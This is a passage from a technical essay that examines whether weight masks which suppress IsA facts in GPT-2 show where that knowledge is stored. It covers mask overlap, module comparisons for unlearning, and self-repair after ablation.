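The random masks removed the same share of every module as the trained masks but suppressed the targets far less. The effect therefore depends on which weights a mask removes within each module, not just how many. Those weights might still store the knowledge, but the module they are in doesn't by itself explain why removing them suppresses the targets.

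The concentration in blocks 7 and 12 may also come from the range of blocks searched. If the first six blocks have already added a word's category to the residual stream, attention in block 7 is the first place where a mask can interfere with it, and the change affects all the later blocks. Attention in block 12 is the last place where a mask can stop information from moving to the end of the prompt. Under this explanation, neither layer would have to store anything. If so, masks limited to the top three blocks should be dense in block 10, and masks limited to the top nine should be dense in block 4. Bayazit and colleagues trained masks on both ranges, so comparing their positions would be an easy way to check.

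There are also reasons to expect more deletions in $W_V$ than in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Changing a query or key matrix alters where a head attends, which can disturb many other predictions that the maintenance losses protect. The gradients for these matrices may also be smaller, because they affect the head's output only through softmax, which responds weakly when the head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. At an attention share of 99%, a small change in that position's score moves the share about 25 times less than at 50%. Gradient descent would then be unlikely to remove those weights, even if they were necessary for retrieving the category.

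A dense $W_V$ could belong to a head that looks up the category or to one that only copies it. Elhelo and Geva's tables of word pairs could help distinguish the two. If the table for head 10 in block 7 gave "communication" a high score in the row for "message", and the mask removed the weights responsible, that would be evidence of storage. A missing entry would be harder to interpret, since heads in block 7 receive vectors that differ considerably from the raw embeddings.

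### Overlap between masks

If a set of triplets had one definite location, separate searches should find the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues trained three masks with different random seeds on each of three target sets, then divided the number of weights that all three masks removed by the number that at least one removed. This overlap was 3.8% for communication, 3.76% for location and 3.5% for representation, or about 3.7% on average. They describe the subnetworks as varying between seeds, as Csordás and colleagues had also found.

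Whether 3.7% is low depends on what chance would produce. Suppose two masks each remove a random share $d$ of the weights. Both remove a given weight with probability $d^2$, and at least one removes it with probability $2d - d^2$. The expected overlap is therefore

$$\text{IoU}_2 = \frac{d^2}{2d - d^2} = \frac{d}{2 - d}$$

At a density of 1.4%, this is about 0.7%. But the reported figures require all three masks to agree, which happens by chance much less often:

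$$\text{IoU}_3 = \frac{d^3}{1 - (1 - d)^3} = \frac{d^2}{3 - 3d + d^2}$$

The overlap expected by chance rises quickly with mask density, so masks will overlap more in modules where they are dense, even if the weights are selected at random.

| Share of weights each mask removes | Chance overlap of two masks | Chance overlap of three masks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.005% |
| 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.007% |
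| 5% | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.37% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

The masks for these three target sets removed 1.2% of the weights on average, or about 510,000 each. All three masks shared nearly 50,000 weights, which is a small part of each mask but more than 700 times the overlap expected by chance. Three random masks of that size would share around 70. The combined size of the three masks implies an overlap of roughly 10% per pair, compared with 0.6% by chance.

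The concentration of removed weights in certain modules explains only a little of the overlap between masks. Even if all the removed weights had been spread evenly across the attention layers of blocks 7 and 12, they would have made up 11% of the weights there, and three masks would have overlapped by only about 0.4% by chance. The actual overlap in the final attention layer was about 10%. The search evidently tends to remove some of the same individual weights whichever seed it starts from.

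It is less clear what those weights do, because masks for different knowledge overlapped almost as much. With the same seed, the masks for communication, location and representation shared 3.56% of their combined weights, and about 12% in the final attention layer. If the shared weights stored facts about communication, masks for communication should overlap more with one another than with masks for location, but the difference was small. Many of the shared weights may instead affect something common to all the target sentences, such as predicting a noun after "is a type of".

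However, the shared seed may have inflated the second figure. A seed normally fixes the random numbers that determine which weights each training step removes. At the start, when every weight has a 45% chance of removal, two runs with the same seed could remove exactly the same weights and then continue along similar paths. The per-seed results (4.08%, 4.01% and 2.65%) also vary more than the per-target ones. A fairer comparison would use masks that differ in both target and seed. If their overlap fell well below 3.7%, some of the overlap between seeds would be specific to the target.

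Bayazit and colleagues point out that although masks from different runs remove mostly different weights, they tend to be dense in similar types of layer at similar depths. The density pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all the runs used the same model, search region and losses, so a bias in the method would appear in all of them.

### Intersections and unions

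The researchers also combined the three masks for each target in different ways, without further training, and measured the effect of removing each combination. Two versions of their paper give different results. The later version also gives exactly the same figures for an experiment that combined masks across targets instead of seeds, which suggests a copying error. The table shows both sets of figures, averaged over the three target sets.

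| Weights removed | Share of maskable weights | Rise in target perplexity, earlier version | Rise in target perplexity, later version | Rise on control triplets, earlier and later version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One seed's mask | 1.2% | 379 | 379 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Those in all three masks | 0.1% | 10.6 | 7.9 | 6.6 and 3.7 |
| Those in at least two masks | 0.5% | 84.8 | 4.9 | 8.9 and 4.5 |
| Those in any mask | 3.1% | 4,013 | 1,984 | 31.0 and 44.9 |

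The disagreement matters little for the main result. In both versions, removing the weights common to all three masks barely suppressed the target knowledge and raised perplexity on the control triplets by about half as much. These weights are therefore not an essential core to which each search added less important ones. Removing every weight that appeared in at least one mask suppressed the targets far more than a single mask did. But it also damaged the controls about as much as removing an equal number of random weights, because training had balanced the side effects of each mask separately.

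One would expect this pattern if many weights each contributed a little to each answer. Suppose 100 weights each add 0.05 to the score of the right word. Deleting any 14 of them lowers the score by 0.7, which roughly halves the probability of an unlikely word. Two masks that each pick 14 at random will share about two weights. Deleting just those two lowers the score by 0.1, so the word keeps about 90% of its original probability. Deleting all 26 that either mask picked lowers the score by 1.3, so the word keeps about a quarter. Either mask alone would look like the place where the knowledge is stored, although all 100 weights contribute equally.

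A chain of steps can also produce low overlap. In the first toy model, the answer needs both the copying weight $c$ and the matrix $M$, so one search might remove $c$ and another $M$. If the model instead holds a fact in two places and either is enough to produce the answer, a successful mask has to disable both, so different searches should overlap more.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many weights the searches had to choose from. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two masks of about 510,000 weights have about 95,000 in common. If both drew evenly from a single pool, that pool would contain

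$$\frac{510{,}000^2}{95{,}000} \approx 2.7 \text{ million weights}$$

This is about 6% of the maskable weights and five times the size of one mask. The real pool is probably larger, because searches that favour certain weights overlap more than searches that draw weights evenly, and more overlap lowers the estimate. On this estimate, far more weights could help to suppress these triplets than a single mask removes. The pool may also contain weights that the searches removed for other reasons.

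### The test for spurious subnetworks

Bayazit and colleagues call a subnetwork spurious if removing it suppresses the target knowledge only because of a particular balance among the remaining weights. For example, the right word might receive +3 from one weight and −1 from another. Deleting the first leaves −1 and makes the word unlikely, but deleting the second as well brings the total back to zero. If suppression depended on many such imbalances, deleting more weights at random should restore some of the knowledge, but small random deletions did not.

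That result reasonably addresses the worry about a fragile balance. But in the example with 100 small contributions, further deletions can only lower the score, so either mask would pass the test even though neither marks a special location. The test shows that a mask's effect is stable, but many different masks can have that effect, as the overlap results show.

Bayazit and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, putting removed weights back at random in steps of 0.1%. The small side effects on control triplets and ordinary text, measured by perplexity, grew at first and shrank only later. They conclude that the masks were slightly overfitted to the controls, though not to the suppression goal.

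If putting some weights back makes results on the control sentences worse, then some deletions must have been offsetting the side effects of others. A weight deleted for that reason is in the mask because of the control sentences, so its position isn't evidence of where the target knowledge is. Masks trained without the suppression loss still removed about a third as many weights as masks trained with all four losses, which also suggests that some weights are removed for reasons unrelated to the target. It isn't known how many of the weights in a normal mask are there for such reasons, but it could be a substantial share.

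### Mask training as a form of learning

Another complication is that a mask can learn information from its training examples, just as ordinary weights do, because gradient descent adjusts a number in the mask for every weight in the network. The clearest demonstrations of this use networks whose weights contain no knowledge.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues trained small image classifiers, then reset every weight to its random starting value and deleted those that had ended training small. Without further training, one network recognised handwritten digits with nearly 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy reached 80% when they kept only large weights whose sign had not changed during training. Replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised it to 86%. A similar network sorted small photographs into ten classes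 with 41% accuracy.

"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" uses the term *supermask* for a mask that gives an untrained network better-than-chance accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the deleted weights were mostly moving towards zero during training, so the mask completes part of that movement in one step. One experiment tested this by freezing deleted weights at zero only if they had moved towards zero, and at their starting values otherwise. After retraining, these networks did at least as well as those with all the deleted weights at zero, which supports the idea that masking is itself a way of training.

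Researchers then trained the mask directly, giving each weight a trainable probability of staying in the network, much like the removal chance $\sigma(l_i)$ in the search for knowledge-critical subnetworks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that this raised accuracy on the photographs to 65.4%, and goes on to find masks for random networks that matched the performance of a fully trained network. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) cites later theoretical results indicating that masking a random network can be as effective as training its weights.

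The same approach works for language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) used a single set of random weights for every layer of a translation model and gave each layer its own mask. On one test, the model scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. With embeddings from a trained model, the score rose to 34.14, 98% of what a small trained transformer achieved. Apart from those embeddings, the model's ability to translate came entirely from the choice of which random weights to keep. The random network held no knowledge of translation before masking, so a map of the remaining weights would not show where such knowledge had been stored.

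Masks are just as capable in pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues nearly matched fine-tuning by masking BERT. They also found that moving in a straight line from the masked model's weights to the fine-tuned model's weights did not cause the sharp loss of performance seen between unrelated solutions. This means that choosing which weights to set to zero had led to much the same kind of solution as adjusting them.

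A mask trained for suppression could learn in this way too. It might find the weights that store the link between "message" and "communication", or it might learn a new rule that makes the model uncertain after these particular sentences. The number of possible masks gives an upper limit on how much it could learn. If a mask removes a share $d$ of the weights, specifying which ones takes about

$$H(d) = -d\log_2 d - (1 - d)\log_2(1 - d)$$

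bits per weight. For $d = 1.4\%$, this is 0.106 bits, or about 4.5 million for the whole mask. That leaves more than 230,000 bits for each triplet in the largest target set, when naming its answer takes only 16.

The usable capacity is certainly smaller. Many different masks have nearly the same effect, and gradient descent can't reach them all. The mask also has to leave other predictions alone. With ten chunks of 512 tokens per step, training compares the masked model with the original on about 200 million word predictions in ordinary text, including repeats. Suppressing an answer inside a trained model is also a smaller change than building a translator from random weights. Still, the usable capacity is far larger than needed to fit 19 sentences one by one.

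The random masks don't control for this, since they aren't trained. A better comparison would be with masks trained to suppress sets of unrelated triplets, such as one about a message, one about a casserole and one about a crate. If those masks were just as small and precise, and were dense in the same attention layers, the size and position of the communication masks would not reflect anything particular to that category.

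Two masks can also look equally good in training and still do different things. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen found several subnetworks within one fine-tuned language model that performed similarly on examples like those in training, but generalised very differently to sentences designed to test syntax. In the same way, if two masks were trained on the same sixteen sentences, one might disrupt the whole category of communication and the other only those sentences, but their effects on those sentences would look the same.

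Testing a mask on knowledge left out of its training, as Holmov and colleagues did with unseen edits, would help to tell these cases apart. An experimenter could train a mask on ten kinds of communication and test it on six others, checking that it leaves unrelated triplets with equally rare words intact. If the mask also made the other six much less likely, the removed weights would have to store the category as a whole or help to read it out. If not, the mask might have removed separately stored triplets or learned to block ten particular sentences.

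## Suppressing knowledge through one module at a time

Bayazit and colleagues trained masks that could remove attention and feed-forward weights in the same run. The masks were densest in attention, but that doesn't show whether a mask confined to attention would have suppressed the triplets, or whether one confined to the feed-forward layers would have worked just as well. Testing this requires at least two separate searches, or arms, each limited to one kind of module. Bayazit and colleagues did restrict some masks to a range of blocks, but every range included both kinds of module.

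### What the random baseline tests

The random masks remove the same share of each module's weights as the trained masks do, so comparing the two can show which weights matter within a module but not which module matters. The trained masks' much stronger suppression could come from the attention weights, the feed-forward weights, or both. Bayazit and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but it follows from their procedure.

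Researchers who prune image classifiers have used the same kind of control. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) shuffled masks within each layer and retrained the networks. Masks chosen before training worked at least as well after shuffling, so only the fraction removed from each layer mattered. Masks that deleted the smallest weights of a trained network worked worse after shuffling. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) also rearranges masks within layers, for the same reason. The masks for GPT-2 clearly depend on individual weights, but testing whether the share deleted from each module has its own effect would require a second random mask that spreads deletions evenly over all modules.

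A first step that takes little compute would be to split a trained mask and apply only its attention deletions, then only its feed-forward deletions. This would show which part of that mask suppresses the knowledge. It wouldn't show how well each module could be used to suppress it, since the search may have settled on attention deletions only because they were slightly easier to use. The maintenance losses also balanced the side effects of the whole mask, so applying only one part could do more harm than applying both.

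Disabling a module's output can't replace a restricted search either. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) examines models adapted with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The added matrices changed only the attention weights $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Yet feed-forward layers accounted for 58.4% of the effect measured by intervening on each layer's output, and attention accounted for 41.6%. The altered attention output passes through later feed-forward layers, so much of the effect shows up in modules whose weights didn't change.

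### How many weights each arm may remove

In GPT-2 small's top six blocks, the attention matrices have 14.2 million weights and the feed-forward matrices have 28.3 million. The unrestricted masks removed about 595,000 of these weights, or 1.4%. An experiment that masks one module at a time could remove the same number from each, which would be 4.2% of the attention weights or 2.1% of the feed-forward weights. It could instead remove 1.4% of each module's weights, which would be 198,000 from attention and 396,000 from the feed-forward layers. It could also remove weights from each module until the damage to the control sentences reaches a fixed level.

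These rules can rank the modules differently. Suppose that removing 100,000 attention weights raises perplexity by 60 on the target triplets and 1.5 on the controls, and that removing 100,000 feed-forward weights raises it by 40 on the targets and 2 on the controls. The results for these invented numbers follow, with attention first in each pair.

| What the two arms have in common | Weights removed | Rise in target perplexity | Rise on controls |
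|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of weights | 600,000 and 600,000 | 360 and 240 | 9 and 12 |
| Share of the module | 200,000 and 400,000 | 120 and 160 | 3 and 8 |
| Damage to controls | 200,000 and 150,000 | 120 and 60 | 3 and 3 |

Attention wins under the first and third rules, and the feed-forward layers win under the second. The result in the last row also depends heavily on the side effects. If removing 100,000 feed-forward weights raised control perplexity by only 0.5, the feed-forward arm could remove 600,000 weights for the same total rise in control perplexity and would win by 240 to 120.

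It is most useful to compare the two arms at equal damage to other behaviour, because removing a knowledge-critical subnetwork has to leave that behaviour intact. Bayazit and colleagues already limit side effects when they choose checkpoints, so an experimenter could apply the same limits to both arms and compare the strongest suppression each achieves within them. The result would still depend on the control set.

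The sparsity loss would need adjusting too. It is an average over the weights that a mask covers, so with the same $\lambda_4$, the penalty for each deletion would be three times as large in an attention-only search as in the unrestricted one, and 1.5 times as large in a feed-forward search. Lowering the final $\lambda_4$ from 3 to 1 for attention and to 2 for the feed-forward layers would equalize the penalty across all three searches.

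GPT-2's dimensions also allow a simpler design. $W_{\text{in}}$ has exactly as many weights as the four attention matrices of its block combined, and so does $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$768 \times 3{,}072 = 4 \times 768^2 = 589{,}824 \times 4$$

If attention, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ were masked in separate arms, each arm would cover 14,155,776 weights in the top six blocks. Masking the same number of weights in each arm would then mean masking the same share, and the sparsity loss would apply to all three arms in the same way.

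Each arm needs both its own random masks and masks trained on unrelated triplets. It also needs several seeds, because variation between seeds could easily hide a difference between modules.

### Pruning neurons to remove a skill

Four studies have compared modules directly, though none of them tested IsA triplets. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove a skill, predicting computer code, while preserving other text. They scored each neuron by its average activation on the two kinds of text, ignoring sign:

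$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average size of activation on code}}{\text{average size of activation on other text} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They pruned feed-forward neurons in one experiment and attention "neurons" in the other. The attention "neurons" are the entries of a head's averaged value vector just before $W_O$. At each of 50 steps, they removed the highest-scoring 2% and recalculated the scores for the remaining neurons. Their main measure is the largest gap, at any step, between the fall in next-word accuracy on code and the fall on other text. A second measure excludes the 50 most common tokens, counts a prediction as correct if the right word is among the model's ten most likely, and covers only the first 20 steps.

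| Model | Main measure: feed-forward | Main measure: attention | Second measure: feed-forward | Second measure: attention | Second measure: whole heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT 1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 65.6 | 37.6 | 15.1 |
| Galactica 1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 65.6 | 35.0 | 15.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa 355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | – | – | – |

Pruning feed-forward neurons separated code from other text better than pruning attention neurons in three of the models, and about equally well in Pythia. Removing whole attention heads worked worst wherever the researchers tried it, so the result depends on whether neurons or whole heads are removed, as well as on the module.

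Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, explains the exception. OPT and Galactica had dropout in their feed-forward layers, while Pythia had none. If this explanation is right, the ranking of modules depends on a model's training. But the models also differ in activation function and other respects, so testing the explanation would require two models that differ only in dropout.

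The feed-forward and attention arms each lose 2% of their neurons at each step, but not necessarily the same number of weights. In a model with GPT-2's proportions, each layer has four times as many feed-forward neurons as attention neurons, and deleting one neuron of either kind removes the same number of weights, so the feed-forward arm would lose four times as many weights per step. The largest gap between the loss of accuracy on the target text and on other text can also occur at very different levels of damage. In a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, feed-forward pruning could cut accuracy on code by about 35% and on other text by 5%, or by 80% and 20% respectively. The second gap is twice as large, but most people would consider a 20% loss on other text harmful.

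Pruning the feed-forward layers was also riskier in Llama 2 7B, where the researchers were removing toxic language. After two pruning steps of 0.5% each, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to zero and its perplexity exceeded 100,000. They saw no such collapse when they pruned only attention neurons. They suspect the pruning hit a few critical neurons, which would fit with other researchers' findings of fragile feed-forward weights.

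### Training one module to forget planted facts

Agrawal and Huang (2025) studied factual knowledge in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*. The organisers of a research competition had fine-tuned OLMo 7B to memorise a set of documents and invented personal details, such as a fictional person's phone number. Competitors had to make the model forget some of this material and keep the rest.

Agrawal and Huang chose layers 0 to 5 based on causal tracing. The tracing restored the whole residual stream, so it couldn't separate the effects of attention and feed-forward modules. To compare the two, they trained only one kind of module at a time in those layers, for eight epochs (passes through the data). The training raised the loss on the material to forget and penalised any rise in loss on the material to keep.

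| Weights trained in layers 0 to 5 | Correct answers on material to forget | Correct answers on material to keep | MMLU score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention | 61% | 96% | 47.2% |
| Feed-forward | 29% | 84% | 47.7% |
| Both | 15% | 95% | 41.0% |

Training the feed-forward layers removed many more of the unwanted answers than training attention did, but it also removed four times as many of the answers the model should have kept. MMLU scores were nearly the same after either kind of training, a few points below the original 50.9%. The difference in forgetting was smaller on a second task, continuing memorised passages, where overlap with the original text was 0.54 after training attention and 0.47 after training the feed-forward layers.

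Both arms were trained for eight epochs, but the feed-forward layers have roughly twice as many weights in this model, and the two arms lost different shares of the wanted answers. Training attention for longer, until it also kept only 84% of those answers, would have been a fairer test. The feed-forward advantage is large enough that it might remain. Even so, the facts were added by fine-tuning, and facts from the model's original training might be distributed differently.

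### Matching the damage in advance

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, came closer to comparing modules at equal damage. They tested the removal of a skill, writing Python, and of knowledge of molecular biology. In Pythia 14M, SmolLM 135M and Llama 3.2 1B, they changed the weights of selected matrices, then retrained the model on the removed material to see how much came back. For each configuration, an automated search tried hundreds of settings and rejected any run that raised the loss on the text to be preserved by more than 0.05, or about 5% in perplexity.

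The best target was the first feed-forward matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, or the gate matrix in models that have one. $W_V$, $W_O$ and the other input matrix of gated layers were possible alternatives. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ disrupted other abilities so much that the researchers recommend leaving them alone. (Pythia combines the query, key and value matrices, so they couldn't test these separately there.)

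This ranking puts one feed-forward matrix at the top and another near the bottom, with parts of attention in between. An experiment that treats the feed-forward layers as a single condition could miss this difference. The result also fits poorly with the idea that the best place to suppress a fact is where it is stored. The key-value account places the content that a neuron adds to the residual stream in $W_{\text{out}}$, yet $W_{\text{out}}$ was one of the worst matrices to change.

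Sondej and colleagues attribute the ranking to how hard the changes are to reverse. Altering $W_{\text{in}}$ or the gate can switch a neuron off. A neuron that stays off passes no gradient to its incoming or outgoing weights, so later training can't easily restore it. If this is the reason, the comparison shows which matrix gives the longest-lasting suppression, and that matrix may or may not store the knowledge.

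They also found that removing individual weights worked much better than removing whole neurons, although training the weights by gradient descent worked better than either. Pochinkov and Schoots's ranking of neurons therefore may not hold for weight masks.

### A strong tracing peak with little forgetting

In *Where Identity Lives* (August 2026), Ko, Jang and colleagues studied knowledge about people in models that process images and text. They fine-tuned the models on photographs and profiles of invented people, then asked questions such as where the person in a picture lives. Causal tracing showed that attention had a strong effect at the last token in the middle to late layers, while feed-forward layers had their largest effect earlier, at the image tokens.

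The researchers then trained LoRA adapters to make the answers about some of these people less likely. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, they compared equal-sized sets of feed-forward layers from different positions in the tracing ranking with the attention layers around the attention peak.

| Layers trained | Correct answers about people to forget | Correct answers about other people |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
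| Feed-forward, strongest tracing effect | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| Feed-forward, middle of the ranking | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Feed-forward, weakest tracing effect | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Feed-forward, random | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention, around its tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Training the best feed-forward set did almost the same damage to answers about other people as training the attention set, but it reduced unwanted answers by 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for attention. This is the clearest equal-damage result in the four studies, and it shows that a tracing peak is a poor guide to where to suppress knowledge. Training the random layers made the model stop answering correctly about anyone, which is the only reason they appear to give the best forgetting.

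The comparison has some weaknesses. It doesn't isolate the effect of module type, because the attention and feed-forward layers were at different depths. Each result comes from a single random seed. Adapters of the same rank also have more trainable parameters on feed-forward matrices, because those matrices are larger.

Another experiment, on LLaVA-1.5 7B, suggests that fine-tuning did store some information about these people in the attention weights. Ko and colleagues copied fine-tuned weights into the version of the model from before fine-tuning and measured the rise in the log-probability of the answers. Copying only the feed-forward weights gave about 80% of the rise from copying both feed-forward and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights gave 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two contributions overlap. If the same is true in Qwen, the feed-forward layers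 could have kept supplying the answers after the researchers changed attention. But the measure covers the whole answer, including stock phrases like "The person currently resides in", so some of attention's 58% may come from wording learned from the profiles.

Other ways of changing attention can suppress facts. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) raises the temperature of the attention softmax, which spreads each head's attention more evenly over the text. Smoothing only the early layers made models much less confident about factual words and had a smaller effect on function words. A weak result from one kind of attention training therefore can't rule out attention as a place to intervene. The smoothing leaves $W_V$ and $W_O$ unchanged, however, so its success doesn't show that attention stores the facts.

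### Learning through one module

Studies of learning have matched the modules more closely. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) compares adapters with about 37,000 trainable parameters each. Adapters on feed-forward matrices stored 51% more information per parameter than adapters on attention matrices. In a separate test with about 410,000 parameters, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much as the attention adapter at one learning rate, and the attention adapter stored nothing at a higher rate. Some of the difference may therefore come from how easily each module trains. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) also found that attention-only adapters were consistently the worst at memorising documents, although it did not give the adapters equal numbers of parameters.

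These results make it plausible that feed-forward layers also store many facts during ordinary training. But an adapter adds information to a finished model, while a mask has to block information that is already there, so the place where a fact is easiest to add may not be where it is easiest to block.

### What the possible results would mean

Even a well-matched comparison between masking attention and masking feed-forward layers can mislead about where a fact is stored. In the first toy model, masking either the copying weight or the feed-forward matrix would suppress the answer, though only the matrix stores it. If attention and a feed-forward layer each held the fact in full, masking only one of them might not suppress it.

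The table assumes arms with equal side effects, searched equally well, on the same IsA triplets.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Only the attention arm suppresses the targets | Attention is the better place to intervene. It may store the category or only carry information to the answer. |
| Only the feed-forward arm does | The feed-forward layers are the better place to intervene. They may store the category or help to identify the subject. |
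| Both arms do | The answer depends on both modules, as successive steps or as partial stores. |
| Neither does, but an unrestricted mask works | Each module can supply the answer without the other, or suppression needs changes in both. |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ give different results | Any claim should name the matrix instead of the whole feed-forward layer. |
| An arm suppresses unrelated triplets just as well | The module is an easy place to suppress short statements, whatever their subject. |
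| The ranking changes between seeds or control sets | The experiment does not establish a ranking of modules. |

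## Whether suppressed knowledge is still in the model

A mask may stop GPT-2 from completing "A message is a type of" with "communication" while the connection stays in the weights. The knowledge could survive in three ways. Another part of the network might supply the answer when the usual part is missing. The model might fail on the tested sentence and still answer a different kind of question. Or the answer might return after a little more training, even if no prompt brings it out. Holmov and colleagues used a mask to reverse ROME edits, showing that facts can stay in the weights after an edit hides them.

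### How a network makes up for a missing part

When researchers ablate one part of a network, later parts often change what they add to the residual stream, which partly makes up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured it in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts.

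The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and run the later layers on the result. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large because later layers also lose input they might need.

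Two changes explain this. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 raised the top word's score more than usual, and late feed-forward layers, which usually lower that score, lowered it less.

Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and a late feed-forward layer subtracts 1.5. After an experimenter removes the attention layer, a backup layer adds an extra 1.2 and the feed-forward layer subtracts 0.6 instead of 1.5. The score falls by 3 − 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the ablation makes the attention layer look less than a third as important as it normally is. The other layers offset 70% of the removed contribution, which is about what McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla's middle layers. They warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a part is unimportant. For example, Ryu and colleagues found that removing attention layers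 did less harm than removing feed-forward layers, but this may be partly because the network compensated better for the missing attention layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

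Self-repair doesn't require a second copy of the fact. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the divisor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, the right word's score changes by

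$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

If a word has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then masking the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 0.30 comes from normalisation, which alone offsets more than half of the 0.51 loss.

Layers also counteract one another without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's output tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and more strongly when the previous layer had added more. GPT-2 did not show this pattern. Ablating a layer in a model with this pattern leaves the next layer less to reverse, so the ablation again has a smaller effect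 than the ablated layer's output would suggest.

Self-repair is less of a problem for a trained mask than for a single ablation. Each training step runs the whole masked model, so the suppression loss reflects any compensation by the remaining weights, and the search can remove those backup weights too. But this makes the mask's location harder to interpret, because the mask may include weights that contribute to the answer only after others are removed.

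### The same fact in another format

In June 2026, Elhelo and colleagues tested whether a model relies on different parts for the same fact when the question format changes. For (France, capital-of, Paris), the formats included an open question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, a question asking which city is *not* the capital, and a statement to judge true or false. Some relations also had two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. The facts concerned capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, so the study did not test IsA triplets.

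The researchers trained a separate mask for each combination of a fact and a format. The masks could remove attention heads and feed-forward neurons from two sizes each of OLMo-2 and Gemma-2. The training objective favoured small sets of these components that were necessary, sufficient and specific. The necessity loss pushed the probability of the right answer towards chance, which is zero for an open question and a quarter for a question with four options. For sufficiency, the researchers restored a set's saved activations after replacing "France" with placeholders such as "xx". The specificity loss penalised effects on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats.

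The researchers then tested the masks on phrasings they had not used in training. The main example used official languages in OLMo-2 7B. The ranges below cover the different formats.

| Result | OLMo-2 7B, official languages | Gemma-2 27B, capitals and official languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall in accuracy on the target fact and format | 29% to 89% | 10% to 93% |
| Change on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format | at most 8% | at most 2% |
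| Lost accuracy recovered by restoring the set's activations | 69% to 102% | 49% to 100% |

A recovery of 102% means that accuracy ended slightly higher than on the intact prompt. Accuracy usually fell least on questions that ask for the wrong answer. In one case the separation was incomplete, because in Gemma-2 27B the parts found for filling in a blank also restored 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.

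A second experiment tested OLMo-3 7B at 105 checkpoints saved during and after its main training. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could already retrieve a fact in one format should be able to retrieve it in another as soon as it learned to handle that format. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, the model could not yet retrieve the fact at that point. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

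This result is weaker than it looks because Elhelo and colleagues counted a format as learned once the model could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. A model at that stage may still miss the other three quarters, so some facts are likely to appear late even if the model has a single store. In formats other than true or false, facts appeared on time in only 3% to 42% of cases when the model had first picked them out in a multiple-choice question, compared with 40% to 90% when it had first produced the answer itself. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so part of the difference may come from how well the model had learned the fact.

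The researchers also checked whether the log-probability of an answer could be written as one number for the fact plus one for the format. It couldn't, because particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variance in the final model. But some of this variance would appear even if every format used the same stored knowledge, because probabilities can't exceed one, so an easy format leaves little difference between a well-known fact and a barely known one.

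### Separate storage or separate readout

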